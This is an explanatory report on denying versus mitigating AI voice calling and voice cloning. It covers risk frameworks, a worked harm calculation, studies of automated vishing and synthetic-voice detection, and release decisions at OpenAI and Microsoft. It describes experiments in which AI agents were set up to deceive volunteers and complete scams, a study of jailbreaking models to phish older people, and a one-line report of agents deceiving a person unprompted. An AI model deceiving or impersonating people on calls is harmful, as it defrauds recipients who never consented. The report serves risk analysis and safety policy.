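# Denial versus mitigation in AI capability approval: voice calling, voice cloning and impersonation

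## What it means to deny a capability rather than mitigate it

Capability approval is the decision whether an AI product may have a given ability, and on what conditions. Suppose an assistant could phone anyone in any voice. One user might have it wait on hold with an insurer, while another might give it a recording of a young man and have it call his grandmother in his voice to ask for bail money. The developer has to decide what the assistant can do before knowing which kind of user will sign up.

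A developer can deny a capability by withholding it altogether, or release it with mitigations, which are safeguards that reduce the chance or size of harm while the capability stays available. Examples include an announcement that an AI is speaking, an identity check on the user, and a daily limit on calls. Some harm will still get past these safeguards, and this is called the residual risk. In partial denial, the developer withholds the most hazardous part of a capability and releases the rest, for instance by allowing calls to businesses but not to private people.

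Companies are making this choice now. Two personal agents, Instinct and Meta's Muse, gained the ability to place calls in September 2026. In *#38*, an issue of his voice AI newsletter, Mehta (2026) noted that some personal agents can call only businesses. When he had one assistant call a friend, the friend learned too little about why an agent was calling. The friend was a recipient, meaning a person who gets an AI agent's call or message, usually without having agreed to it.

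Call recipients are the people at risk from social engineering, in which someone deceives or pressures a person into giving up information, money or access. Social engineering by phone is called vishing, or voice phishing. Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person to produce speech that sounds like them, which lets the caller pose as someone the recipient trusts. A developer can rule out cloning by offering only preset voices, a fixed set of synthetic voices that it has chosen.

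Outsiders see little of how developers reach these decisions. Developers give some of their reasons in system cards, the reports they publish on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product. When a developer gives no reason, outsiders can see from the product's limits what it withheld, but they can only infer why.

### Model, tools and safeguards

Whether an assistant can impersonate someone's grandson depends on which part of the assistant you consider. The speech model may well be able to imitate him, but it cannot call anyone until someone connects it to a phone line. The phone line is a tool, meaning a function outside the model that an agent can use, like a browser or an email account. Once the line is connected, a filter may still block the request.

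Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, separates the same layers in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Capabilities are what a system can do under ideal conditions, affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorizations to use them. The playbook recommends limiting affordances and permissions to what the task strictly needs, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous, or at what level. The playbook addresses AI systems escaping human control, but the same reasoning applies to fraud, since a developer can deny a model access to a phone line without first determining how persuasive the model is.

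*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines *K* as the set of actions an agent is technically capable of, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings, and *A* as the ceiling of authority declared by the person or body in charge. Neither a capability nor a role raises that ceiling. For example, an agent does not gain the right to phone customers at home just because it works as a receptionist.

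A capability has been denied, rather than mitigated, if the system can't use it even when someone persuades the model to try. Suppose a developer instructs its assistant never to call private numbers but connects it to an ordinary phone line. This is mitigation, because the system can still place private calls, and anyone who talks the assistant out of its instructions can get it to do so. If the phone tool itself connects only to a list of business numbers, this is partial denial, because persuading the model won't make the tool call a number that isn't on the list. The boundary is less clear in practice, since someone can get a private number onto the list. But the two designs fail in different ways, and product announcements often describe them in the same words.

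### Four responses to a risk

Risk managers across industries sort their options in much the same way. *Manage*, a chapter of the AI risk playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four options: avoid, accept, mitigate or transfer the risk. The 2009 edition of the international standard ISO 31000, quoted in BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, makes finer distinctions. It describes avoidance as "deciding not to start or continue with the activity" that creates the risk, and it splits mitigation into removing the source, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences. It also allows for taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, as most product launches do.

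Denying a capability avoids its risk, while mitigation makes harm less likely or less severe. Checking users' identities makes harm less likely because fewer impostors get as far as a call. Suspending an account after its first complaint limits the damage because the scam ends after ten calls instead of ten thousand. Partial denial avoids one portion of the risk and leaves the developer to reduce or accept the rest.

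A company shares risk when it sells voice calling to other businesses and makes them contractually responsible for getting the recipient's consent. According to ProtectUK, the British police's security guidance, sharing a risk does not remove accountability for it. Every release also involves accepting some risk, because no set of mitigations stops everything. A careful developer estimates this residual risk before accepting it.

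An organization can deny a capability before or after it has tried to mitigate the risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework that the agency is revising, places an initial go/no-go decision before the detailed work of measuring and managing risks. It also calls for the residual risk of a system ready for deployment to stay within the organization's tolerance. A calling feature could fail at the go/no-go stage because no one can give a good reason for it to speak in a stranger's voice. It could also pass that stage and fail after months of testing because its safeguards let too much misuse through.

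### Steps between denial and open release

Most decisions fall between refusing an ability to everyone and giving it to everyone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to generative models: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through the developer's own interface, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. OpenAI staged the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full one nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists impersonating others in email among the misuses that prompted the delay.

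For a product that places calls, the steps look more like this:

| Step | What it would mean for the calling assistant | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff place test calls | Stop at any time; insiders and theft are the remaining dangers |
| Selected partners | A few companies call under contract | Choose and drop partners, inspect how they use it |
| Verified users | Anyone who proves their identity can call | Trace a call to a person, ban that person |
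| Partial denial | All users can call, but only businesses and only in preset voices | Widen or narrow the permitted calls |
| General release | All users can call any number in any voice, with mitigations | Filter, monitor, suspend accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the voice model and run it | Almost nothing |

The measures in the first three rows restrict who may use the ability, while partial denial restricts what the ability includes. A developer can therefore combine them, for example by letting only verified users place calls, and only to businesses.

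Companies also show abilities they have not released. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Block presented Dessa, a speech model that laughs and interrupts as people do, as a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. Solaiman had already warned that cherry-picked examples give outsiders little insight into what a system can do or what effects it would have.

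Every row except the last describes a form of what the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes this as the developer providing a capability through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. MAIAM proposes that regulators run the tiers instead of developers. Neither arrangement fully keeps out unapproved people because, as Solaiman points out, approved users can share their credentials or their screens.

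Estimates of how much each safeguard reduces exposure to misuse are mostly guesswork. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives each release condition an exposure score, with an ordinary public API at 1 and open weights at 2. Safety filters lower the API's score only to between 0.45 and 0.60. An API restricted to trusted users scores 0.001 against the least sophisticated of five classes of misuser and 0.09 against the most sophisticated, who may get in through front companies or compromised accounts. These scores are modeling assumptions, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, vetting users reduces exposure far more than filtering their requests, though an organized fraud ring may well be closer to the most sophisticated class than to the least.

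Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row describes a step that a developer cannot undo. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards and any watermark that would identify its audio as synthetic. A developer that publishes the weights of a voice-cloning model therefore cannot choose denial for that model later.

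### The basic calculation

NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. For a calling feature, that becomes:

**Expected loss = N × a × s × L × (1 − m)**

*N* is the number of calls in a month, *a* the share of them that are abusive, *s* the share of abusive calls that succeed (which researchers can test in experiments), *L* the average loss per success, and *m* the share of the harm that mitigation stops. Companies seldom publish a calculation this explicit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their safety frameworks typically set no numerical risk thresholds, unlike those used in aviation or nuclear power.

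Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant places 10 million calls a month and 2% of them, or 200,000, are abusive. If 2% of the abusive calls succeed and each victim loses $5,000, then without mitigation 4,000 people lose a total of $20 million a month. Suppose also that the feature is worth $10 million a month to its users and the company that sells it. It then passes the approval test only if mitigation cuts the loss to $10 million a month or less, which means stopping at least half the harm.

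If the abusive share is 0.1% and nothing else changes, there are 10,000 abusive calls, 200 victims and $1 million in losses. In that case, the capability is approved without any mitigation.

| Abusive share of calls | Victims a month | Loss without mitigation | Harm that mitigation must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | $100 million | 90% |
| 2% | 4,000 | $20 million | 50% |
| 1% | 2,000 | $10 million | none (break-even) |
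| 0.1% | 200 | $1 million | none |

The total swings because one abusive call cancels the value of a hundred average calls. An average call is worth $1, and an abusive call costs its recipient $100 on average (2% of $5,000). The calls therefore do more good than harm only if fewer than one in a hundred is abusive, and the developer cannot observe that rate before launch.

Unlike mitigation, partial denial changes which calls the assistant can make and leaves *m* unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that calls to private people provide 30% of the feature's value and 90% of the loss. Restricting the assistant to calling businesses leaves $7 million of value and $2 million of loss, a surplus of $5 million. Full release does better than that only if mitigation stops more than 75% of the harm. A developer that compares full release only with total denial will set the bar too low, at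 50%.

### What the sum leaves out

The feature's $10 million benefit goes to users and the company, while the $20 million loss falls on recipients, who did not consent and get no share of the gain. Ordinary risk paperwork can miss these recipients. NIST has organizations document residual risk to the buyers and end users of an AI system, and someone who only answers the phone is neither, although other parts of the NIST framework do ask about effects on individuals and society. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines "stakeholder" broadly enough to include anyone affected by a decision. One crude correction is to weight recipients' losses more heavily, though the arithmetic doesn't determine how much more. If each dollar they lose counts as two, mitigation in the main example must stop 75% of the harm instead of 50%.

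The developer also has to estimate *m*, and usually cannot estimate it well. The same ISO standard notes that controls may not always have the effect their designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on how well AI safeguards work across real-world uses as limited. In the example, if the developer knows only that *m* is between 30% and 80%, the loss could be anywhere from $14 million to $4 million, and the approval line falls in the middle of that range.

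*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a developer might do better. The developer pays a red team to try to evade its safeguards and records how many harmful requests the team gets through per hour of effort. It compares that effort with the time real misusers would be willing to spend. It keeps testing after release, because safeguards can weaken as the pool of adversaries grows. The developer also restricts access before the estimated risk crosses a preset threshold.

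Their example concerns novices who spend more than two weeks on a single attempt at large-scale harm. The method suits phone fraud less well in one respect, because a scammer who finds a way around the safeguards can reuse it on every later call, and *m* may therefore fall sharply between one test and the next. Denial leaves less to estimate, since an assistant without a phone line cannot place scam calls.

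The abusive share can also change, because an easy product attracts people who could not have managed the same thing by themselves. The GPT-2 report by Solaiman and colleagues already described simple interfaces as a substantial threat because they enable otherwise unskilled abusers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a wider reach brings in more malicious users along with the legitimate ones. In the comfortable version of the example, 10,000 abusive calls cause a $1 million loss. If word spreads and another 90,000 abusive calls arrive, the loss rises to $10 million and eliminates the surplus.

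Some of the abuse would have happened anyway, since scammers have other tools. The feature should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) built a framework on that idea and applied it to misuses including voice-cloning scams. Clymer and colleagues similarly subtract the risk without the product from the risk with the product and its safeguards. Suppose the people behind the 200,000 abusive calls would otherwise have made as many by other means, with a success rate of 1.5% instead of 2%. They would have taken $15 million without the feature, so it adds $5 million in losses and passes without any mitigation.

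The same 200,000 calls can justify denial or approval, depending on what the callers would have done without the feature. A developer has a strong incentive to assume the callers would have found another way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that when this argument is used repeatedly, many small marginal risks, each acceptable compared with the technology already available, can add up to a large one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of whether to release open-weight AI, suggests that the decision memorandum should state each class of actor's chance of getting access with and without the release, the evidence for those estimates, and what would reopen the decision. The same practice would suit a calling feature.

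## How well automated phone scams work on people

The harm calculation for a calling feature includes *s*, the share of abusive calls that succeed. Measuring *s* directly would require having an AI phone strangers and take their money, which would be unethical. Researchers have instead played synthetic voices to listeners and had AI systems phone paid volunteers, so every study replaces some part of a real scam with something harmless.

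### Why fraud works by phone

Someone who gets a suspicious email can wait an hour or show it to a friend before responding, but a caller expects an answer within seconds. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) notes that live conversation leaves less room for reflection, and cites a 2019 study by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls even while expressing suspicion.

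A caller's voice also gives the recipient reasons for trust that are unrelated to the request. Accent affects how susceptible people are, and many listeners take hesitation and emotion as signs of sincerity. If the voice is cloned from a relative's, the recipient may think the relative is calling.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, note that internet calling lets fraudsters display a false number and reach people anywhere at little cost. They describe phone scams as more successful than email scams but harder to scale, because each call used to require a human caller. An AI system removes that limit. Their system, ViKing, could run many calls in parallel, at an average cost of 39 cents per scam attempt.

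### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

Bhatti and colleagues tested whether people can hear that a scam caller is synthetic. They wrote four scam openings, about a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a game show. A human speaker and a commercial synthetic voice each read every opening twice, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two US adults listened to all of them and labeled each one human, AI or uncertain.

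The average listener identified 6 of the 16 clips correctly, or 37.5%. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners took pauses, filler words and breathing as evidence of a human speaker, but the scripts for both kinds of clip contained the same filler words. People who had taken cybersecurity training did only slightly better, averaging 6.4 correct. Listeners were highly confident in many of their wrong answers.

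The researchers describe the listeners' 37.5% accuracy as worse than chance, but this overstates the result because they counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer. Someone who answered "uncertain" on a quarter of the clips and guessed at random on the rest would also average 37.5%. The researchers' other measure, sensitivity, compares how often listeners answered "AI" for synthetic clips and for human ones, and it was near zero. The listeners probably could not tell the two apart, rather than consistently mistaking one for the other.

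The sample was small, and the synthetic clips used only two voices, both male and American. The listeners had nothing at stake and could not ask the caller questions. On a real call, the recipient has more chances to notice something odd but is also under more pressure to ignore it.

These were generic voices, like the presets a developer might offer. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) tested cloned voices by playing listeners pairs of clips and asking whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices. Only 27% of listeners accepted every cloned pair as the same person, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair.

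*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI voices seem more human than real ones, as some AI-generated faces do. It found that the voices sounded realistic, but not more human than real ones. A grandmother knows her grandson's voice better than the study's listeners knew the speakers, which should help her recognize a fake, but she would hear it over a phone line, during what sounds like an emergency.

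Even a product restricted to preset voices can therefore pass for a human being.

### The ViKing experiment

Recognizing a synthetic voice protects people only if they then refuse the caller's request. In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues tested whether people comply, using a system built on GPT-4-Turbo, a model now several generations old. They paid 240 online volunteers to each play a secretary at a fictional company and gave them a mix of public and confidential information about the company.

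ViKing phoned each volunteer three times. Two of the calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed an address. In the other, ViKing tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious. The researchers did not tell the volunteers beforehand that the callers were bots. They split the volunteers into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

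| Instructions to the volunteers | Disclosed confidential information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also: don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also: examples of such information, including passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also: scammers have already targeted this company by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 124 people (52%) disclosed something confidential. The strongest warning more than halved the disclosure rate, but a third of those who received it still disclosed something. Of the 116 who did not disclose, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, and the bot then hung up. Longer attempts also succeeded less often. Both findings fit the idea that a phone scam depends on getting an answer before the recipient has time to check.

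After the calls, the researchers revealed that the callers had been AI, and 82% of the volunteers said they had realized this immediately or after a few exchanges. Even if everyone who failed to notice disclosed information, at least a third of all the volunteers must have noticed and disclosed it anyway. Hindsight may have inflated the 82%. Still, announcing that the caller is an AI may protect recipients less than a developer would hope, because real companies also use AI callers and recipients have no particular reason to refuse one.

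The percentages in the table are not estimates of *s*. A volunteer loses nothing by giving out an invented social security number, and someone playing a secretary may feel they are supposed to be helpful. But the volunteers had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which could have made them warier than usual. The researchers also excluded 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine, though a real scammer would count those calls as failures.

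The ViKing experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have. Figueiredo and colleagues themselves warn against applying the numbers to the real world. They suggest a more realistic trial inside a company's security training, where the employees would be doing their own jobs.

Age made no statistically significant difference, but the volunteers were 37 on average and the oldest was 68, so the experiment provides little evidence about people in their eighties.

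ViKing was clumsy by current standards. Its average reply time exceeded 2.1 seconds in a quarter of the calls, and it sometimes talked over people. About a third of the volunteers rated its voices as mostly or completely artificial. Those who disclosed information tended to rate the voice as more realistic, which suggests that newer, more natural-sounding speech models would do better. However, being fooled could also have led people to rate the voice more generously.

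A successful attempt cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the researchers had warned the volunteers. The researchers suggest that the extra cost of calling alert people might deter criminals, but that seems unlikely when a single victim can lose thousands of dollars. At 39 cents a call, a scammer who takes $5,000 from each victim covers the cost of the calls if about one call in 13,000 succeeds, although turning a password into money takes further work.

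### From a password to stolen money

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave a voice agent based on GPT-4o a web browser and had it attempt five common scams, five times each. A researcher played a victim who believed whatever the agent said. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the scam on real websites, for example by moving money out of a Bank of America account.

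The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). It got into a Gmail account three times out of five but completed a bank transfer only once. That transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes. Successful scams cost less than $0.75 each on average. Many attempts failed because of ordinary errors, such as the agent mishearing a username or password.

Each scam was attempted only five times, so one more successful bank transfer would have doubled that scam's success rate from 20% to 40%. The experiment also didn't test persuasion, because the victim was cooperating. Its results are best read as a measure of how well the technical steps of a scam could be automated in 2024, while ViKing gives a rough measure of how well automated calls persuade people.

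In both experiments the researchers had set the agent up to deceive, but agents in a British test deceived a real person without being told to.

### Comparing AI with human scammers

The marginal risk of a calling feature depends partly on whether AI callers succeed more often than human ones. ViKing cannot show whether they do, and the existing comparison comes from text chat. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks building a friendship or romance before steering the victim toward a fake investment.

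In one study, 22 participants chatted for a week with two partners they believed were people, but one was an AI agent. When each partner made a request, 46% of participants (ten people) did what the AI asked and 18% (four people) did what the human asked. Participants also rated the AI significantly higher on trust.

Ten against four is a large difference, but the trial was very small, and going along with a request in a study is not the same as sending someone your savings. The result may not carry over to the phone, since a chat partner can take minutes to reply without arousing suspicion, nobody hears its voice, and a friendship that develops over a week is unlike a three-minute call about an emergency. Still, the trial undermines the assumption that automated scams must be a cheaper but less convincing version of human ones.

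Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made contact with targets and built trust through scripted conversations, the work AI could most easily take over. The insiders said the operations already use language models widely. Automation would remove much of the cost of housing and guarding workers.

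### Older people and the effect of warnings

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The volunteers received the emails as themselves, unlike the ViKing participants, who were playing the role of someone in an invented job. The email rate cannot be assumed to hold for calls, especially calls in a relative's voice.

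For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about scams that imitate family members. Participants often relied on people they trust to help them spot a scam. Focus groups can show how people think they protect themselves, but they don't measure how often people fail. If this habit is common, a cloned voice is well suited to exploit it, because the scammer poses as someone the victim would otherwise ask for advice.

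*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Korean experiment on whether a warning during the call helps. In it, 98 people heard a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, adapted from real cases, and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group got no help, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third had an AI assistant that predicted the scammer's next move at every stage.

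When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.2 among people with no help, 6.0 among those given a single warning and 6.3 among those with the assistant. By the final stage it had fallen to 4.4 in the unaided group, but only to 5.6 and 5.7 in the other two. One well-timed warning therefore had most of the effect of the assistant's running commentary.

The researchers had told participants that the caller might be a scammer, so suspicion was high from the start, and they measured suspicion rather than whether anyone would have paid. A warning of this kind also has to come from the recipient's phone or carrier, so the developer of a calling agent cannot count on recipients getting one.

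### Losses reported to the FBI

Unlike experiments, police data cover real victims and losses, but the role of AI is uncertain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's complaint center in 2025. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), no earlier edition had detailed AI-related losses.

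The figure covers every kind of AI-related crime, and calls are probably a small part of it. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, and the FBI says they rely on mass-produced chat conversations and faked videos and voices of celebrities and executives. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million, AI-related government impersonation for $7 million, and fake technical support for $19 million. Even if all the losses in those last three categories came from calls, they would be less than 4% of the AI total. Some investment and business scams also involve calls, but the FBI does not count those separately.

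A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. The total may be too high because some complainants blame AI wrongly, or too low because others never suspect it, as the FBI acknowledges for investment scams. Government impersonation and fake technical support cost people $2.9 billion in 2025 across all complaints, with or without AI, and complaints mentioning AI account for only about 1% of that. Either scammers hardly used AI in these two kinds of scam, or their victims could not tell. The listening tests make the second explanation plausible, but they cannot show how much of the $2.9 billion involved undetected AI.

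People over 60 filed at least 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered at least 39% of the losses. These shares are minimums because complainants do not have to give their age. The average loss was about $112,000 for people over 60, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. Older people may lose more because they have more savings, not necessarily because they are easier to fool.

### Which terms of the harm calculation are measured

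The studies and the FBI's figures fill in some terms of the calculation better than others.

| Term | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, calls a month | The developer's own records | Known after launch; the developer can cap it |
| *a*, abusive share | None from these studies; the FBI counts complaints, not calls | Guess |
| *s*, success rate | 33% to 77% disclosure in role-play (Figueiredo and colleagues); 36% completion with a cooperative victim (Fang and colleagues) | Parts measured, under artificial conditions |
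| *L*, loss per success | About $40,000 per AI-related complaint (FBI) | Measured, but only among people who complain |
| *m*, harm stopped | Warnings cut disclosure by more than half in role-play (Figueiredo and colleagues) | Mostly a guess |
| Advantage over human scammers | 46% against 18% compliance, in text chat (Gressel and colleagues) | Measured once, not for calls |

The evidence for *m* is weaker than it looks in the table. The warnings in the ViKing experiment came from the volunteers' supposed employer, and a developer cannot brief every stranger its product might call. A developer could apply content filters itself, but when Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used filters on romance-baiting conversations, the filters caught none of them. Each message looked like ordinary friendly talk. A phone scam that asks outright for a password should be easier to catch, but Gressel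 and colleagues did not test one.

*L* is probably too high. The $40,000 average includes the very large losses of investment scam victims, and people who lose $200 seldom file a complaint. Complaints about AI-related government impersonation, which is closer to a typical scam call, average about $27,000, but there were only 260 of them.

Combining the two 2024 experiments gives a rough value for *s*. If a third of the people who answer disclose what the caller wants, and the agent can turn that into a bank transfer one time in five, about 7% of answered calls end in a theft. Real recipients have more to lose than role-players, and many never pick up, so the true rate may be far lower. But current agents are much more capable than GPT-4o was, which would tend to raise the rate.

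The earlier example assumed a 2% success rate and a $5,000 loss, so an abusive call cost $100 on average and the break-even point was one abusive call in 100. With a 7% success rate and a $27,000 loss, the average cost rises to about $1,900 and the break-even point falls to one abusive call in 1,900. The studies don't establish which of these is closer to the truth, or how many of a product's users would be scammers, especially when criminals can buy calling services made for them.

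## Voice cloning at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has been able to clone voices since late 2022 but still does not offer cloning to the general public. Microsoft withheld one cloning model and published another, which it then tried to withdraw. Both companies now sell cloned voices to approved business customers.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 29, 2024) describes Voice Engine, a model that uses text and a 15-second recording of a person speaking to produce natural-sounding speech in that person's voice.

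OpenAI's June follow-up, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), explains the method. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker is most likely to make for a given text. To produce speech, it starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result closely matches how the person in the sample would say the words. OpenAI does not retrain the model for each speaker, so cloning another person takes only another 15 seconds of audio.

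By the time of the announcement, Voice Engine had been in public use for six months. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023 and for a text-to-speech service for developers that November. For the developer service, professional actors agreed to have their voices cloned, and Voice Engine made six preset voices from their 15-second recordings. OpenAI withheld the ability to clone other voices by supplying new recordings.

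OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to Voice Engine in late 2023. The education company Age of Learning used it for children's lessons, and HeyGen used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, used it to give them spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal language popular in Kenya. Livox offered distinctive voices to people who cannot speak. At the health system Lifespan, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. They took their sample from a video recorded for a school project, the kind of video a scammer could also use.

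The partners had to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. They could not impersonate a person or organization without consent or a legal right, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace where clips came from, and monitored how the partners used the model. The ban on user-created voices probably reduced the risk most, because it meant that only a handful of known organizations could choose whom to clone.

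OpenAI's stated reason for holding back was the potential for misuse, which it called especially pressing in an election year. It also wanted to give society time to adapt, and it encouraged four changes:

- banks and others should phase out the use of a voice as proof of identity;
- policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices;
- the public should learn what AI can do, including that it can deceive;
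- developers should speed up work on tracing the origin of audio and video.

OpenAI did not make these changes formal conditions of release. It did say that any broad deployment should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures.

The announcement contains no estimate of the harm OpenAI expected and no level of risk at which it would release the model. Most of the four changes also have no clear point of completion. For example, nobody can say when the public has learned enough about deepfakes. A no-go list protects politicians and celebrities, but not a young man whose voice a scammer might use to ask his grandmother for bail money. He would depend entirely on the consent check.

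### Custom voices in 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI was exploring ways to let developers bring their own voices that would "align with our safety standards." That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, which reproduces a voice from a recording, and suggested it for customer support agents and brand characters. OpenAI limited the service to eligible customers "to ensure safe use" and required them to go through its sales staff.

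The restriction survived the next big release. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) opened the company's newest voice model to developers in September, with support for phone calls, but still sent anyone who wanted a custom voice to the sales team. On October 16, OpenAI added a way for every API customer to create a voice from a written description. Customers now have three sources of voices, as OpenAI sets out in its guide for developers:

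| Source of the voice | Who can use it | What the customer must prove | Limit per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's preset voices | All API customers | Nothing | Only the voices on the list |
| A written description | All API customers | Nothing | 100 voices |
| A recording of a person | Eligible customers | Spoken consent from the same person | 20 voices |

An eligible customer clones a person's voice by uploading two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording, at most 60 seconds long, is the voice sample to copy. OpenAI rejects it if the speaker does not match the one who gave consent.

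Microsoft requires a similar recording for the cloned voices it sells, but the sentence the speaker reads must include the speaker's name and the name of the company that will use the voice. A recording made for one company therefore cannot easily pass as consent given to another. OpenAI's sentence does not identify the speaker or the customer. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), an August notice to customers, extended the use of approved custom voices to automated phone agents, again only if the voice talent explicitly consents.

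OpenAI has thus put in place one of the two safeguards it called for in 2024. Its guide does not mention a no-go list or define an eligible customer. Salama did not explain what had changed since the company held Voice Engine back. The consent check and business demand for branded voices are plausible reasons for the change, but they are inferences.

The check would also exclude the young patient who took part in the 2024 pilot, unless OpenAI made an exception. She had lost her fluent speech, so she could hardly have read a sentence aloud in the voice recorded in her school video. An automatic comparison of two recordings could not establish what she wanted, though her doctors could do so by other means.

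A voice made from a description has no original speaker who could be asked for consent. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, and it forbids children's voices. But customers can specify a voice's age, accent, pitch, raspiness and pace, and creating one costs nothing. Someone could describe a grandson's voice without naming him, make 100 attempts and keep the closest. Still, listeners in the test of cloned voices seldom confused two people who sounded alike, so a similar voice is much less effective for impersonation than a cloned one.

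### VALL-E 2, VibeVoice and Dessa

Microsoft researchers presented their own cloning model in *VALL-E 2* (2024), less than three months after OpenAI's preview. The project's web page, *VALL-E Family*, describes the model as the first of its kind to reach "human parity" on two standard collections of recorded speech. Microsoft meant that the output scored better than genuine recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. The page includes demonstrations made from samples as short as three seconds. In July 2026 it still said that Microsoft had no plans to put the model into a product or open it to the public.

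The press reported Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E 2 as a safety decision. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* called the model too dangerous to release. Microsoft called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and listed impersonation and the spoofing of voice identification as potential risks, but did not say that these risks were why it withheld the model. Misuse was probably part of the reason. But withholding VALL-E 2 did not end Microsoft's voice cloning business, which serves customers who can show consent.

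In August 2025 Microsoft, by contrast, published a text-to-speech model for anyone to download. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's code page, describes a model that can generate conversations of up to 90 minutes among as many as four speakers. The model could also copy a voice from a short reference clip. Eleven days after the release, Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code because it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent." The removal notice does not describe what they had done.

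In the first version of its notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the whole project page until it was confident that out-of-scope use "is no longer possible." No company can meet that condition once people have downloaded a model, and the current notice omits it. The page now marks the demonstration as disabled but still links to the model's weights, and outsiders have kept copies of the code available. The withdrawal made VibeVoice less convenient to find and run but did not affect anyone who already had it.

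In December 2025 Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model that speaks in real time, using voices Microsoft supplies. Within two weeks the company had added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 English voice styles. This looks like partial denial, because Microsoft released the speech generation but left out voice cloning, though on its page it does not connect this design to the earlier misuse.

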